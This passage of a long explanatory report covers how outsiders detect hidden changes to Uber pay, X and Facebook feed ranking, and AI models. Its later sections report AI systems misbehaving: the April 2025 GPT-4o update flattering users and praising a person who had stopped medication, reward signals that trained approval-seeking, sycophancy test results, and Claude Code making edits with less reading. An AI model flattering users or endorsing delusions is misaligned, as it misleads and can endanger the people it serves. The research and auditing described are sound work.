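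Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting time or predictability. Demand, traffic, the number of drivers and drivers' habits may also have changed. Their volunteers were a small fraction of the UK's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and people with grievances may have been more likely to sign up. About 58% of the volunteers were under 40, compared with 32% of private hire drivers in figures from London's transport regulator.

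Comparing prices at a single moment, as in the grocery experiment, avoids many of these confounders. Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers price more than 40 routes on Uber and Lyft at nearly the same time. The volunteers saw several prices for every route, and on the 30 routes they checked remotely, the median gap between the highest and lowest price groups was 50%. Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* reports Uber's response that market conditions at the exact moment of a request could explain the differences. But such a test includes no earlier prices, so it cannot show whether Uber's pricing has changed.

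### American estimates with opposite trends

Uber made a similar change in many American markets in 2022, and two research projects have estimated its share of fares there. For FairFare, the Colorado project, Calacci and Rao obtained the trip histories of 45 drivers through Argyle, a service that retrieves payroll records with a worker's permission. Uber's share averaged 30% across 76,625 rides, while the drivers had guessed 55%. The share peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, fell to about 24% in 2024 and then began to rise again.

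Len Sherman of Columbia Business School found the opposite trend, estimating that Uber's US take rate rose from about 32% when upfront pricing began to 42% at the end of 2024. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (Ocampo, 2025) cites this figure. It was written for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for a legal limit on the companies' take rates.

The projects used different drivers, and Colorado may not match the rest of the country. They may also have measured Uber's cut differently. Ocampo reproduces pay statements on which Uber attributed 17% to its own share, 45% to the driver's, and 38% to taxes and operating expenses. Uber's cut is therefore either 17% or 55%, depending on whether that 38% is included. FairFare used the amounts that Argyle listed as platform fees and excluded rides on which Uber lost money. This exclusion raises the average, so it cannot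 explain why FairFare's figure for 2024 is so much lower than Sherman's.

Calacci and Rao could not compare pay before and after the new rule at all, because Uber does not publish when each region switched.

Sherman's June 2026 follow-up covered about 50,000 trips over nine years, and The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* reports that Uber kept more than half the fare on some of them. But all the trips came from three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa. If trips by the same driver are even slightly correlated, with the ICC of 0.05 used earlier for chatbot requests, the design effect is about 834. The 50,000 trips would then provide about as much information about what drivers in general experience as 60 trips by 60 different drivers.

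FairFare has since grown to cover four million rides across more than 1,000 accounts, according to *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency* (Schwarz, 2025).

### Whether legally obtained records are outside observation

The Oxford researchers had more data than any driver could see in the app. The files came from Uber's internal systems, and such files can include profiles and scores that the company assigns to people. An investigator who used those scores to explain Uber's decisions would have gone beyond outside observation.

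The study's main findings depend on fares, payments and working times. The passenger could see each fare and the driver could see each payment, so in principle they could have compared the two amounts at the end of the trip. The data requests let the researchers pool these outputs after Uber had stopped drivers from doing so. The researchers never saw the pricing formula or the aim that Uber had given it. In this sense the study is still outside observation, though it relied unusually heavily on the company's cooperation.

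That dependence creates problems that screenshots do not. Uber decided what each field contained and could change it without explanation, as it did in 2022. Getting the files often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. Because the evidence came from the company under investigation, the researchers also had to check it against other sources. Binns and colleagues confirmed fares with drivers and passengers. Calacci and Rao's team ordered rides from a colleague who drove for Uber and compared what both phones showed with Argyle's records.

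### What the new pricing was for

Drivers suspected that Uber was learning how little each of them would accept. In The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch warned that an algorithm could do this, but said he had no evidence that Uber's did. He argued that the secrecy made the suspicion impossible to check. Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) is less cautious, describing dynamic pay as "continually probing what rates workers will accept". It cites the Oxford study as the most comprehensive evidence on dynamic pay in the UK.

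The study does not establish that the pricing system's objectives changed. Uber could have taken a larger cut of expensive trips to earn more from passengers who would pay more, or to subsidise cheap trips that drivers would otherwise refuse. Drivers whose hourly pay held up had accepted slightly more of the trips Uber offered them. Uber may have rewarded them for accepting, or they may have spent less time waiting.

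A direct test would compare what Uber offered different drivers for the same trip, including the offers they turned down. Organisers in Colorado considered collecting offers, but each one disappeared from the screen after 15 to 30 seconds, often while the driver was at the wheel.

The clearest evidence of Uber's aim came from its chief executive, who told investors in February 2024 that the company was targeting trips at drivers according to their preferences and behaviour, with the focus on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This confirms that Uber was personalising offers, but it doesn't show whether the "right price" was the lowest one a driver would take.

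### Disclosure laws and lawsuits

Organisers used FairFare's findings in the negotiations over Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-075* (2024), which became law in June 2024. Examples of cuts of at least 80% helped them more than the averages, which were lower than drivers had expected. Since February 2025, ride companies in Colorado have had to tell drivers after each trip what the passenger paid and what the driver received, both excluding tips, so drivers there have less to work out for themselves.

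The Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics' *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion (“INFO”) #23B* (2025) spells out the details. The two amounts must appear on the same screen, in larger type than the rest, and drivers must be able to look them up for at least a year. At least monthly, companies must also send each driver a summary that separates time spent waiting, driving to pickups and carrying passengers. Drivers can use the summary to tell whether lower earnings come from worse pay or longer waits.

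From 1 August 2026 the companies must also send the state a report every six months, with details of a sample of trips and the hours, miles and pay of every driver. Including every driver would avoid the selection bias of studies that rely on volunteers. None of these rules requires a company to disclose its formula or what the formula is meant to achieve.

The Empowering App-Based Workers Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would go further by capping the company's share of each fare at 25%, according to Ocampo. Drivers would again have an exact rule to check every trip against.

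The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems affect their pay and conditions and what the main parameters are. Platforms must also inform workers before making changes that affect working conditions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive does not apply to the UK, where the Oxford drivers worked.

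Those drivers may instead get an answer from a Dutch court. In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International sued Uber in Amsterdam, where Uber's European data controller is based, on behalf of drivers in the UK and six EU countries. Richardson (2026) reports in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* that the organisation considers Uber's pay and allocation systems unlawful automated decisions under data protection law, and wants compensation and an order to stop the alleged harm. TaxiPoint reports that another group is recruiting UK drivers for a separate action that would include dynamic pricing.

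For the Amsterdam case, the claimants commissioned the economics consultancy Oxera, which estimated that affected UK drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, and £3.44 an hour in real terms. It estimated that Dutch drivers had lost €7,500 a year since 2022. The British hourly figure is close to the £3.14 fall in the Oxford study, but the two estimates cover different periods, and both rely on data from drivers. To show that dynamic pricing caused the losses, the claimants will need a credible estimate of what drivers would have earned without it, accounting for changes in demand and the number of drivers over the same years.

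## Changes to social media ranking at X and Meta

Uber drivers had a record of what each trip paid, but people who suspect that a social media company has changed its feed usually have only public counts of each post's views, likes and shares. Those counts depend on both the company's ranking and people's interest in the post, so a change in either could explain a sudden rise.

### How a feed ranks posts

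A ranked feed typically predicts how likely a user is to like, share or reply to each available post. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds the results and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. They have a 4% chance of liking a political argument and a 5% chance of replying. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, the photo scores 0.11 and the argument 0.09, so the photo comes first. If the company raises the weight of a reply to 5, the photo scores 0.15 and the argument 0.29, so the argument comes first. The company has shifted the feed's objective from approval towards conversation without changing the predictions.

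Someone's posts can also reach more people when nobody has changed the weights. If users begin replying to a politician more often, the predicted chance of a reply rises, so the feed ranks the politician's posts higher and more people see them. An outsider who sees only the view counts cannot easily distinguish this from a decision to promote the politician.

### A break in engagement with Elon Musk's posts

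Elon Musk, the owner of X, endorsed Donald Trump in a post shortly after a gunman tried to assassinate Trump on 13 July 2024. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) examined whether X then began to favour Musk's account. They collected views, retweets and likes from 1 January to 25 October for Musk and other prominent political accounts, including those of Tucker Carlson, Donald Trump Jr., Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris.

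The researchers began with a structural-break test, which looks for a date when a series of measurements moved to a new level, without the analyst having to name the date in advance. According to *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024), they used the CUSUM (cumulative sum) version, which subtracts the overall average from each observation and keeps a running total of the differences.

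Suppose an account's posts get 4, 5, 3, 4, 8, 9, 7 and 8 million views over eight days. The average is 6, so the daily differences from it are −2, −1, −3, −2, 2, 3, 1 and 2. The running total of these differences falls to −8 on the fourth day and then rises back to zero, which places the break between the fourth and fifth days. Any series has a lowest point, so the analyst must also check that the total fell further than chance would explain.

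The test placed the break in Musk's engagement at about the time of his endorsement. Graham and Andrejevic then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. The last column here divides Musk's growth by that of the other accounts:

| Measure | Musk's account | Other accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
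| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

Iyer reports that Musk's posts averaged 4.43 million more views than the other accounts' posts before the break, and then gained about 6.4 million more views per post than the others did. Part of that larger gain reflects Musk's higher starting point. The reported figures imply that his posts averaged nearly 5 million views before the break, while the others' averaged a few hundred thousand. If every account's views had grown by the same 57%, Musk would still have gained about 2.5 million more views per post than the others.

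A second comparison, of 56,184 posts from five Republican-leaning and five Democratic-leaning accounts, found a break on 14 July in every kind of engagement. The Republican accounts gained an additional 952,300 views, but they too had started from a higher level, and the two groups did not differ significantly in retweets. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* objects that the groups were not alike, because the Democrats were all lawmakers or political leaders, while the Republicans were commentators and Trump's son.

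### The shooting and the endorsement

Pixel Envy also notes that the paper never mentions the assassination attempt. The omission is serious because a structural-break test identifies only the date of a break, and this one had at least three possible causes: the assassination attempt, the endorsement and any change to X's ranking.

The comparison accounts deal with some of this problem, since the shooting made many people pay more attention to politics, which would have raised engagement with all the accounts. But difference-in-differences also requires that Musk's engagement would have grown at the same rate as theirs if X had left the ranking alone. That is hard to believe, because over the following months Musk gave more than $100 million to a pro-Trump campaign group, interviewed Trump live on X and offered $1 million a day to selected voters, all of which gave people new reasons to look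 at his posts.

Likes per view are a little more informative. They rose by about 20% for Musk and about 46% for the other accounts. Musk's smaller increase would make sense if X had shown his posts to more people with little interest in them, or if his new role had attracted people who were merely curious. Showing his posts to uninterested people should by itself have lowered his likes per view, but whatever raised the figure for the other accounts may have offset that.

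Some reasons to suspect changes in X's ranking come from outside the data. In 2023 Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers boost his posts after a Super Bowl tweet by President Biden outperformed his own. X published its ranking code in March of that year, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) says this made the system open to audit. But when Pixel Envy checked the public code in 2024, the latest change dated from July 2023, so X had either not changed the ranking since then or not published the changes.

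The study therefore establishes a break in engagement and provides good evidence that Musk gained more than the comparison accounts, but it doesn't establish that X changed its ranking. A better test would have recorded what the same users saw in X's ranked and chronological feeds before and after 13 July. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) used 120 test accounts to record what X showed them, but started in October, too late to capture what X showed before 13 July.

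### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

Meta changed Facebook's feed while researchers working with the company were measuring it. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the ranked one. Their paper, published in Science in 2023, reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Many readers took this as evidence that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation.

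But Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election, many of them meant to make misinformation less visible. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) checked their effect using a separate dataset that Meta supplied to academics, with view counts for links shared at least 100 times. It classified more than a thousand news sources using ratings of factual accuracy from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the months before and after. Ratings from another service, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

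The two percentages allow a rough correction. For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had 59.1. If the emergency measures had reduced the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 59.1 ÷ 0.76, or about 78 units, without them. The ranked feed would then have had 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. But only 51 of the experiment's 91 days fell on or after 3 November. If the reduction applied only to those days, the corrected figure is about 32%.

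Under both corrections, the ranked feed has less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The corrections are approximate, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of election rumours may have hidden some of the measures' effect. They suggest that Guess and colleagues were right that Facebook's ordinary ranking reduced untrustworthy content, but overstated the size of the reduction.

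### Facebook's own list of measures

Bagchi said in a University College Dublin (UCD) announcement that the team became concerned when they realised their experiment had overlapped with a change Facebook was known to have made. Bagchi and colleagues then used view counts to estimate the size of the change, but they had not discovered it from their statistics.

Facebook later gave a full list of the measures, with dates, to the congressional committee investigating the attack on the Capitol. On 5 November 2020 the company began demoting posts that matched keywords for claims of voter fraud. Two days later it began demoting news from publishers with low "news ecosystem quality" scores and promoting news from those with high ones. These secret ratings of publishers' journalism normally had only a minor role in ranking, according to Media Matters' *Facebook reportedly tweaked its algorithm*.

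The list gives the cause and the purpose, neither of which the view counts could reveal. It also shows that the 24% is not a clean before-and-after estimate. Facebook had introduced some measures in October, so the "before" period was already unusual. It weakened the publisher measure in stages from 1 December, ended it on 10 December, and used it again from 13 January to 16 February. One of the measures most relevant to news was therefore off for more than a month in the middle of the "after" period.

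Those dates allow a sharper test. If the publisher measure caused much of the fall, untrustworthy sources should have regained views after 10 December and lost them again after 13 January. The attack on 6 January, which prompted Facebook to bring the measure back, is an obvious confounder, but few others would follow that schedule.

Meta responded that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions during the study. Meta and its research partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Science's editor in chief, Holden Thorp, said no correction was warranted, but the journal published an editorial warning readers about the emergency measures. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the original paper that a different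 ranking system might have given different results, but they had not reported that the system changed during the experiment.

In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) rejected the charge that academics in the project had let Meta control how they coded their variables. Their response answers a complaint about independence, but it doesn't fix the problem with the comparison group.

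Later results from the same collaboration have the same weakness. In a study published in July 2026, researchers removed posts by repeat sources of misinformation from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers around the time of the 2020 election. They found no change in beliefs or attitudes, but UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) points out that the emergency measures were already reducing misinformation for everyone else.

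### Facebook's reduction of news

Outsiders can learn the dates of some ranking changes from public announcements. Meta said in February 2021 that it would test showing people less political content, extended the policy over the next two years and ended it in January 2025. For *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) collected 7.9 billion reactions to posts by 40 American news organisations. They compared these organisations with 21 pages unrelated to news, such as Walmart's and the NFL's.

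Reactions to news fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose by 78%. News organisations had not cut back on posting, and traffic to the news websites the researchers could check was fairly stable, so a general loss of interest in Facebook or in news explains little of the fall. However, the comparison may exaggerate the fall, because removing news from a feed makes room for posts from Walmart and the NFL, and so the policy probably affected the comparison pages too.

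The structural-break test found 11 breaks, but matching them to causes was harder. The researchers had compiled 399 policy announcements over about nine years, or one every eight days, so almost any break would fall near an announcement. They concentrated on the most important ones, but several of the matches are still weak. They link a break in April 2020 to the presidential election that November, although the pandemic, which had just begun, could also explain it. The range of likely dates for a break in spring 2022 ends two days before the announcement matched to it. Meta may have changed the feed before announcing it, or the break may have had another cause.

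Average reactions per news post rose from 633 to 1,193 around the time Meta ended the policy. This recovery is better evidence than any single break, because an alternative explanation would have to account for both the long decline and the reversal. Talaga and colleagues acknowledge that Trump's return to office might explain part of the reversal.

### A randomised audit of X's feed

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues avoided the problem of dates by comparing two feeds at the same time. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Nature, 2026) reports their experiment, which they ran in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned American users to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the study. Several hundred also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see under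 each setting.

| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Each person's two feeds came from the same moment, so the ranking caused these differences, not a news event. The differences don't show whether X wanted to promote conservatives. Posts in the ranked feed also had nearly five times as many likes as those in the other feed, so a system built only to maximise responses might have produced the same tilt if conservative posts drew more responses. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company.

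Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made users 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect in the other direction, possibly because people kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed. Because earlier rankings helped determine whom a user follows, the chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline.

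The experiment took place a year before Musk's endorsement, so it cannot show whether X changed the feed in July 2024. Repeated audits would provide the missing baselines, and software can now automate much of the process. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) used AI agents to compare X's two feeds and found 39% more toxic content and 14% more political content in the ranked one. Comparing these figures with the 2023 results would not be enough to show that the feed changed, because the two projects used different accounts and categories.

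### Access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms and search engines. They can ask a company for publicly accessible data, such as posts and their view counts. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request the company's internal data, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator, tells researchers to check first whether public data would be enough.

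The studies of Musk's account and Facebook's news pages lacked internal records of who saw which posts and when engineers changed the ranking. But vetted access is for research on systemic risks in the EU, so a study of an American election might not qualify.

The process has also been slow to start. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. The Commission has already fined X, and it cites the case as enforcement of the duty to provide public data. Vetted researchers must request particular data, so they still need some idea of what a platform changed, and when, before applying.

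## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

The studies of X and Facebook had to infer a change in ranking from its effects. ChatGPT users noticed a change within days, and their guesses can be checked because OpenAI then explained how it had altered the training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The updated model praised users and endorsed their ideas regardless of merit, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

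### How users' ratings became a training reward

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and each has a weight. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the combination of this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

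An invented example shows how that can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan. The primary signal scores honest criticism at 0.8 and a flattering answer at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has all the weight, training favours honesty. If the ratings have 40% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and the flattering one scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72. Training favours flattery once the ratings have more than a third of the weight, even though nobody has changed the primary signal or decided to reward flattery.

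OpenAI gave no figures for the real weights, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Throughout, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, included an instruction not to flatter users, so the written objective stayed the same while the training objective changed.

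### What the tests showed before release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a new model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users who keep the old one, people seemed to like the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users given the new version preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

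OpenAI wrote that some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch felt this one was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a different account, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to the over-the-top validation and that staff had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of its good results with users, and later called that decision wrong.

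The A/B test may well have measured approval accurately, but it could not be an independent check because the new reward had trained the model to win approval.

### What users noticed

Complaints spread over the weekend of 26 and 27 April. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, described one screenshot in which GPT-4o warmly encouraged someone who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". In a test quoted by VentureBeat (2025), someone posed as a user who had stopped taking medication and left their family over radio signals in the walls, and GPT-4o replied that it was proud of them.

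OpenAI made its first fix late on Sunday, about two days after it had finished releasing the update, by editing the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Users could detect a change this large without statistics. Suppose the share of answers containing unearned praise had risen from 10% to 60%. By the sample-size formula for rates, about 11 answers from each period would be enough to notice the rise. Many users had that many because ChatGPT stores past conversations. The update also reached almost everyone who used the default model, so unaffected conversations did not dilute the effect.

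The complaints are weaker evidence of what most users thought. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one in 100,000 had complained publicly, there would have been 5,000 posts. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Nolan, suggested that flattering answers win a side-by-side comparison but that people come to hate flattery when it is everywhere. The people who complained may also have had different tastes from those who clicked thumbs-up.

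### Guesses about the cause

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced the update on X, so users could connect the new behaviour to it. They could not tell which part of the update caused the change, and the most specific explanation they found was wrong.

An OpenAI employee wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, then compared leaked copies from before and after the first fix. The old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid sycophantic flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase was not the cause, although the comparison had seemed to show that it was. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. The problem came from training,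 and the edit was a temporary remedy that could work even though the old prompt was not the cause.

Other guesses were closer. Piper suspected A/B tests of new personalities, and Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI in 2023, wrote on X that flattery was the inevitable result of shaping models with such tests. Both were reasoning from how companies develop chatbots. The screenshots alone fit equally well with a bad system prompt, a new training reward or a deliberate attempt to keep people talking.

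The last of these, which some users alleged, concerns the objective, and even the inside accounts leave it partly open. Training rewarded the model for winning approval, but the version OpenAI chose to release had also done well at bringing people back each day, a measure that ChatGPT's managers valued. Because flattery can both please people and bring them back, nobody outside could have distinguished a model trained to please from one selected because it kept people coming back.

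### Whether users would have noticed a slower change

If the same rise from 10% to 60% had come in ten steps of five percentage points, detecting the first step alone would have taken about 680 answers from before it and 680 from after it. Detecting one of the middle steps would have taken more than twice as many. Comparing the first month with the last would have taken only about 11 answers from each, but somebody would have had to go back to the early answers, as developers later did with their logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

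The previous GPT-4o update, released on 27 March, is an example of a milder change. Crouse (2025), in *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem*, reported complaints about it on 22 April, two days before the next update began. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* quotes a post from 18 April calling ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met". So some users noticed the change, but OpenAI left the March version in place.

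The rollback then restored this version. Altman had said that the "last couple of" updates, which included this one, were too sycophantic, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries the company did not want to lose the update's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced. It was more balanced than the model OpenAI had just withdrawn, but that was an easy standard to meet.

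People also have to dislike a change before they complain about it. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. They had noticed the new behaviour and mistaken it for insight. When OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 in August, other users complained that it was cold. Anyone counting complaints would have raised an alarm when OpenAI reduced the flattery but missed some of the people it had affected most.

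Less noticeable changes have lasted longer. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned when users chose its "Extended" setting. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the reduction to 10 January and the correction to 4 February, 25 days later.

### The hidden model switches of September 2025

In September 2025 users discovered from a label that ChatGPT was answering some messages with a model they had not chosen. On 27 September a user posted on X that the technical data accompanying ChatGPT's replies included the model name gpt-5-chat-safety. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that others confirmed similar results.

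The following day, Lex (2025) published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, which examined 48 exchanges. When the user plainly asked ChatGPT to condense its last reply, the request went to the model the user had chosen. A similar request that began by praising the reply and called ChatGPT by a pet name went to the safety model. As with the Shipt pay formula, one record was enough to establish that a switch had happened.

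OpenAI had already announced on 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. After the discovery, Turley (2025), the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the company was testing a safety router. The router worked message by message on "sensitive and emotional topics", a broader category than acute distress, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, reports that paying users were angry that they could not turn the router off.

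Users had therefore detected the switches and correctly attributed them to a router. Lex also concluded that the router's real function was to police emotional relationships with the model. The 48 exchanges cannot establish that, because Lex classified only messages that had triggered a switch, so the number of emotional messages that went through normally is unknown. A crude detector of distress would also react to harmless affection. On OpenAI's forum, a user in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025) was equally sure that the router's purpose was to save money.

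A later forum post, *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, describes the same gap. The writer exported their ChatGPT data and found that every message had been answered by a different model from the one they had selected. They then had to ask other users whether this was a fault or an A/B test.

### Measuring flattery from outside

No such label exists for flattery, but researchers have developed tests for several forms of it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes three, which measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it repeats the user's opinions, and how often it protects the user's self-image at the expense of candour. The April update's praise for bad ideas falls mostly under the third. Such tests can use people's responses as a baseline. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study of advice about personal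 relationships in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

Outsiders have used these methods to find changes between releases. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) put 350 prompts to eight versions of Google's Gemini and had an AI judge score 8,830 answers from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5. Without special instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 for the 2.0 generation to 2.64 for 2.5. Across all conditions, the best version of the 3.0 generation scored 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43. That 3.0 version was also the judge, which is a conflict of interest, although a Chinese model used as a second judge largely agreed with it. The human check is weak because the five raters were Keough, three relatives and one other person.

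Keough also found that a short instruction to put truth before agreement lowered the average from 2.21 to 1.16, a larger change than the one between generations. An outsider who saw such a drop could not tell whether the company had retrained the model or added a few sentences to its system prompt.

Regular testing is now cheap. In Parikh's *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), the tests run through endpoints cost a median of three cents per model. Parikh used short scenes in which a user pressed a model to do things such as accept false arithmetic or write a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of the 38 models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025.

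But whether newer models look less sycophantic depends heavily on the wording. For Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, 106 models answered yes or no to questions about 20 everyday choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh tried both options for every choice, so a model's own preference cancelled out. The table gives the average share of answers that agreed with the user:

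| Neutral question | Neutral | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

In the first and third rows, the models seem to resist a user who is seeking agreement, while in the second they hardly react. Most of this difference between rows comes from the neutral question used as the baseline. In every row, the models agreed far more with a hesitant user than with a confident one. They also agreed 24 points more often when the user simply said they had settled on Luna. If a company trains its models not to give in to questions ending in "right?", a test that uses only those questions will find the problem fixed, even if the models still give in to other phrasings. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes a similar problem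 with other sycophancy tests, whose scores change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

When Parikh repeated part of the test on 91 models, their ranking stayed almost the same, but individual results changed by four points on average. A tracker that tested the right form of flattery could therefore detect a jump as large as the one in April 2025, but a drift of two or three points would look like ordinary variation.

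The causes of the trend remain uncertain. After the April episode, OpenAI added a training reward to reduce sycophancy, and its later models resist "right?" more strongly. But GPT-4.1, released earlier that April, already agreed 16 points less often with "right?" than with the neutral question, so the new reward cannot explain the whole trend. Parikh tested versions of four openly published model families saved at different stages of training, and found that the preference for hesitant users appeared only after the initial training on text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish such intermediate versions of their main models.

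Parikh's yes-or-no tests also used API endpoints, with no system prompt and no earlier conversation. A change made only to ChatGPT's system prompt, like OpenAI's fix on 27 April, would not change the scores.

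## Developers' log analysis of Claude Code in spring 2026

Developers who used Claude Code had more detailed records than ChatGPT users. The tool runs on a developer's own computer, where a Claude model reads and edits files and runs commands. The tool saves a log of every session but by default deletes it after a few weeks, so many people who became suspicious in March 2026 no longer had a baseline from before February.

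Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed the most detailed complaint on 2 April 2026, on Claude Code's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Ben Vanik, who worked with her, posted the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). He wrote in *Issue*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, that he was the complaint's author. But according to a closing note, Claude Opus 4.6, the model under investigation, produced the complaint from the logs of its own sessions.

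### What changed in the logs

The report covers 30 January to 1 April. It draws on 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls (single actions, such as reading a file) and 17,871 blocks of reasoning (text the model generates before it acts). Its main measure is how many files Claude Code read per edit. Programmers normally read related code before changing anything, so a lower number suggests less careful work.

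| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

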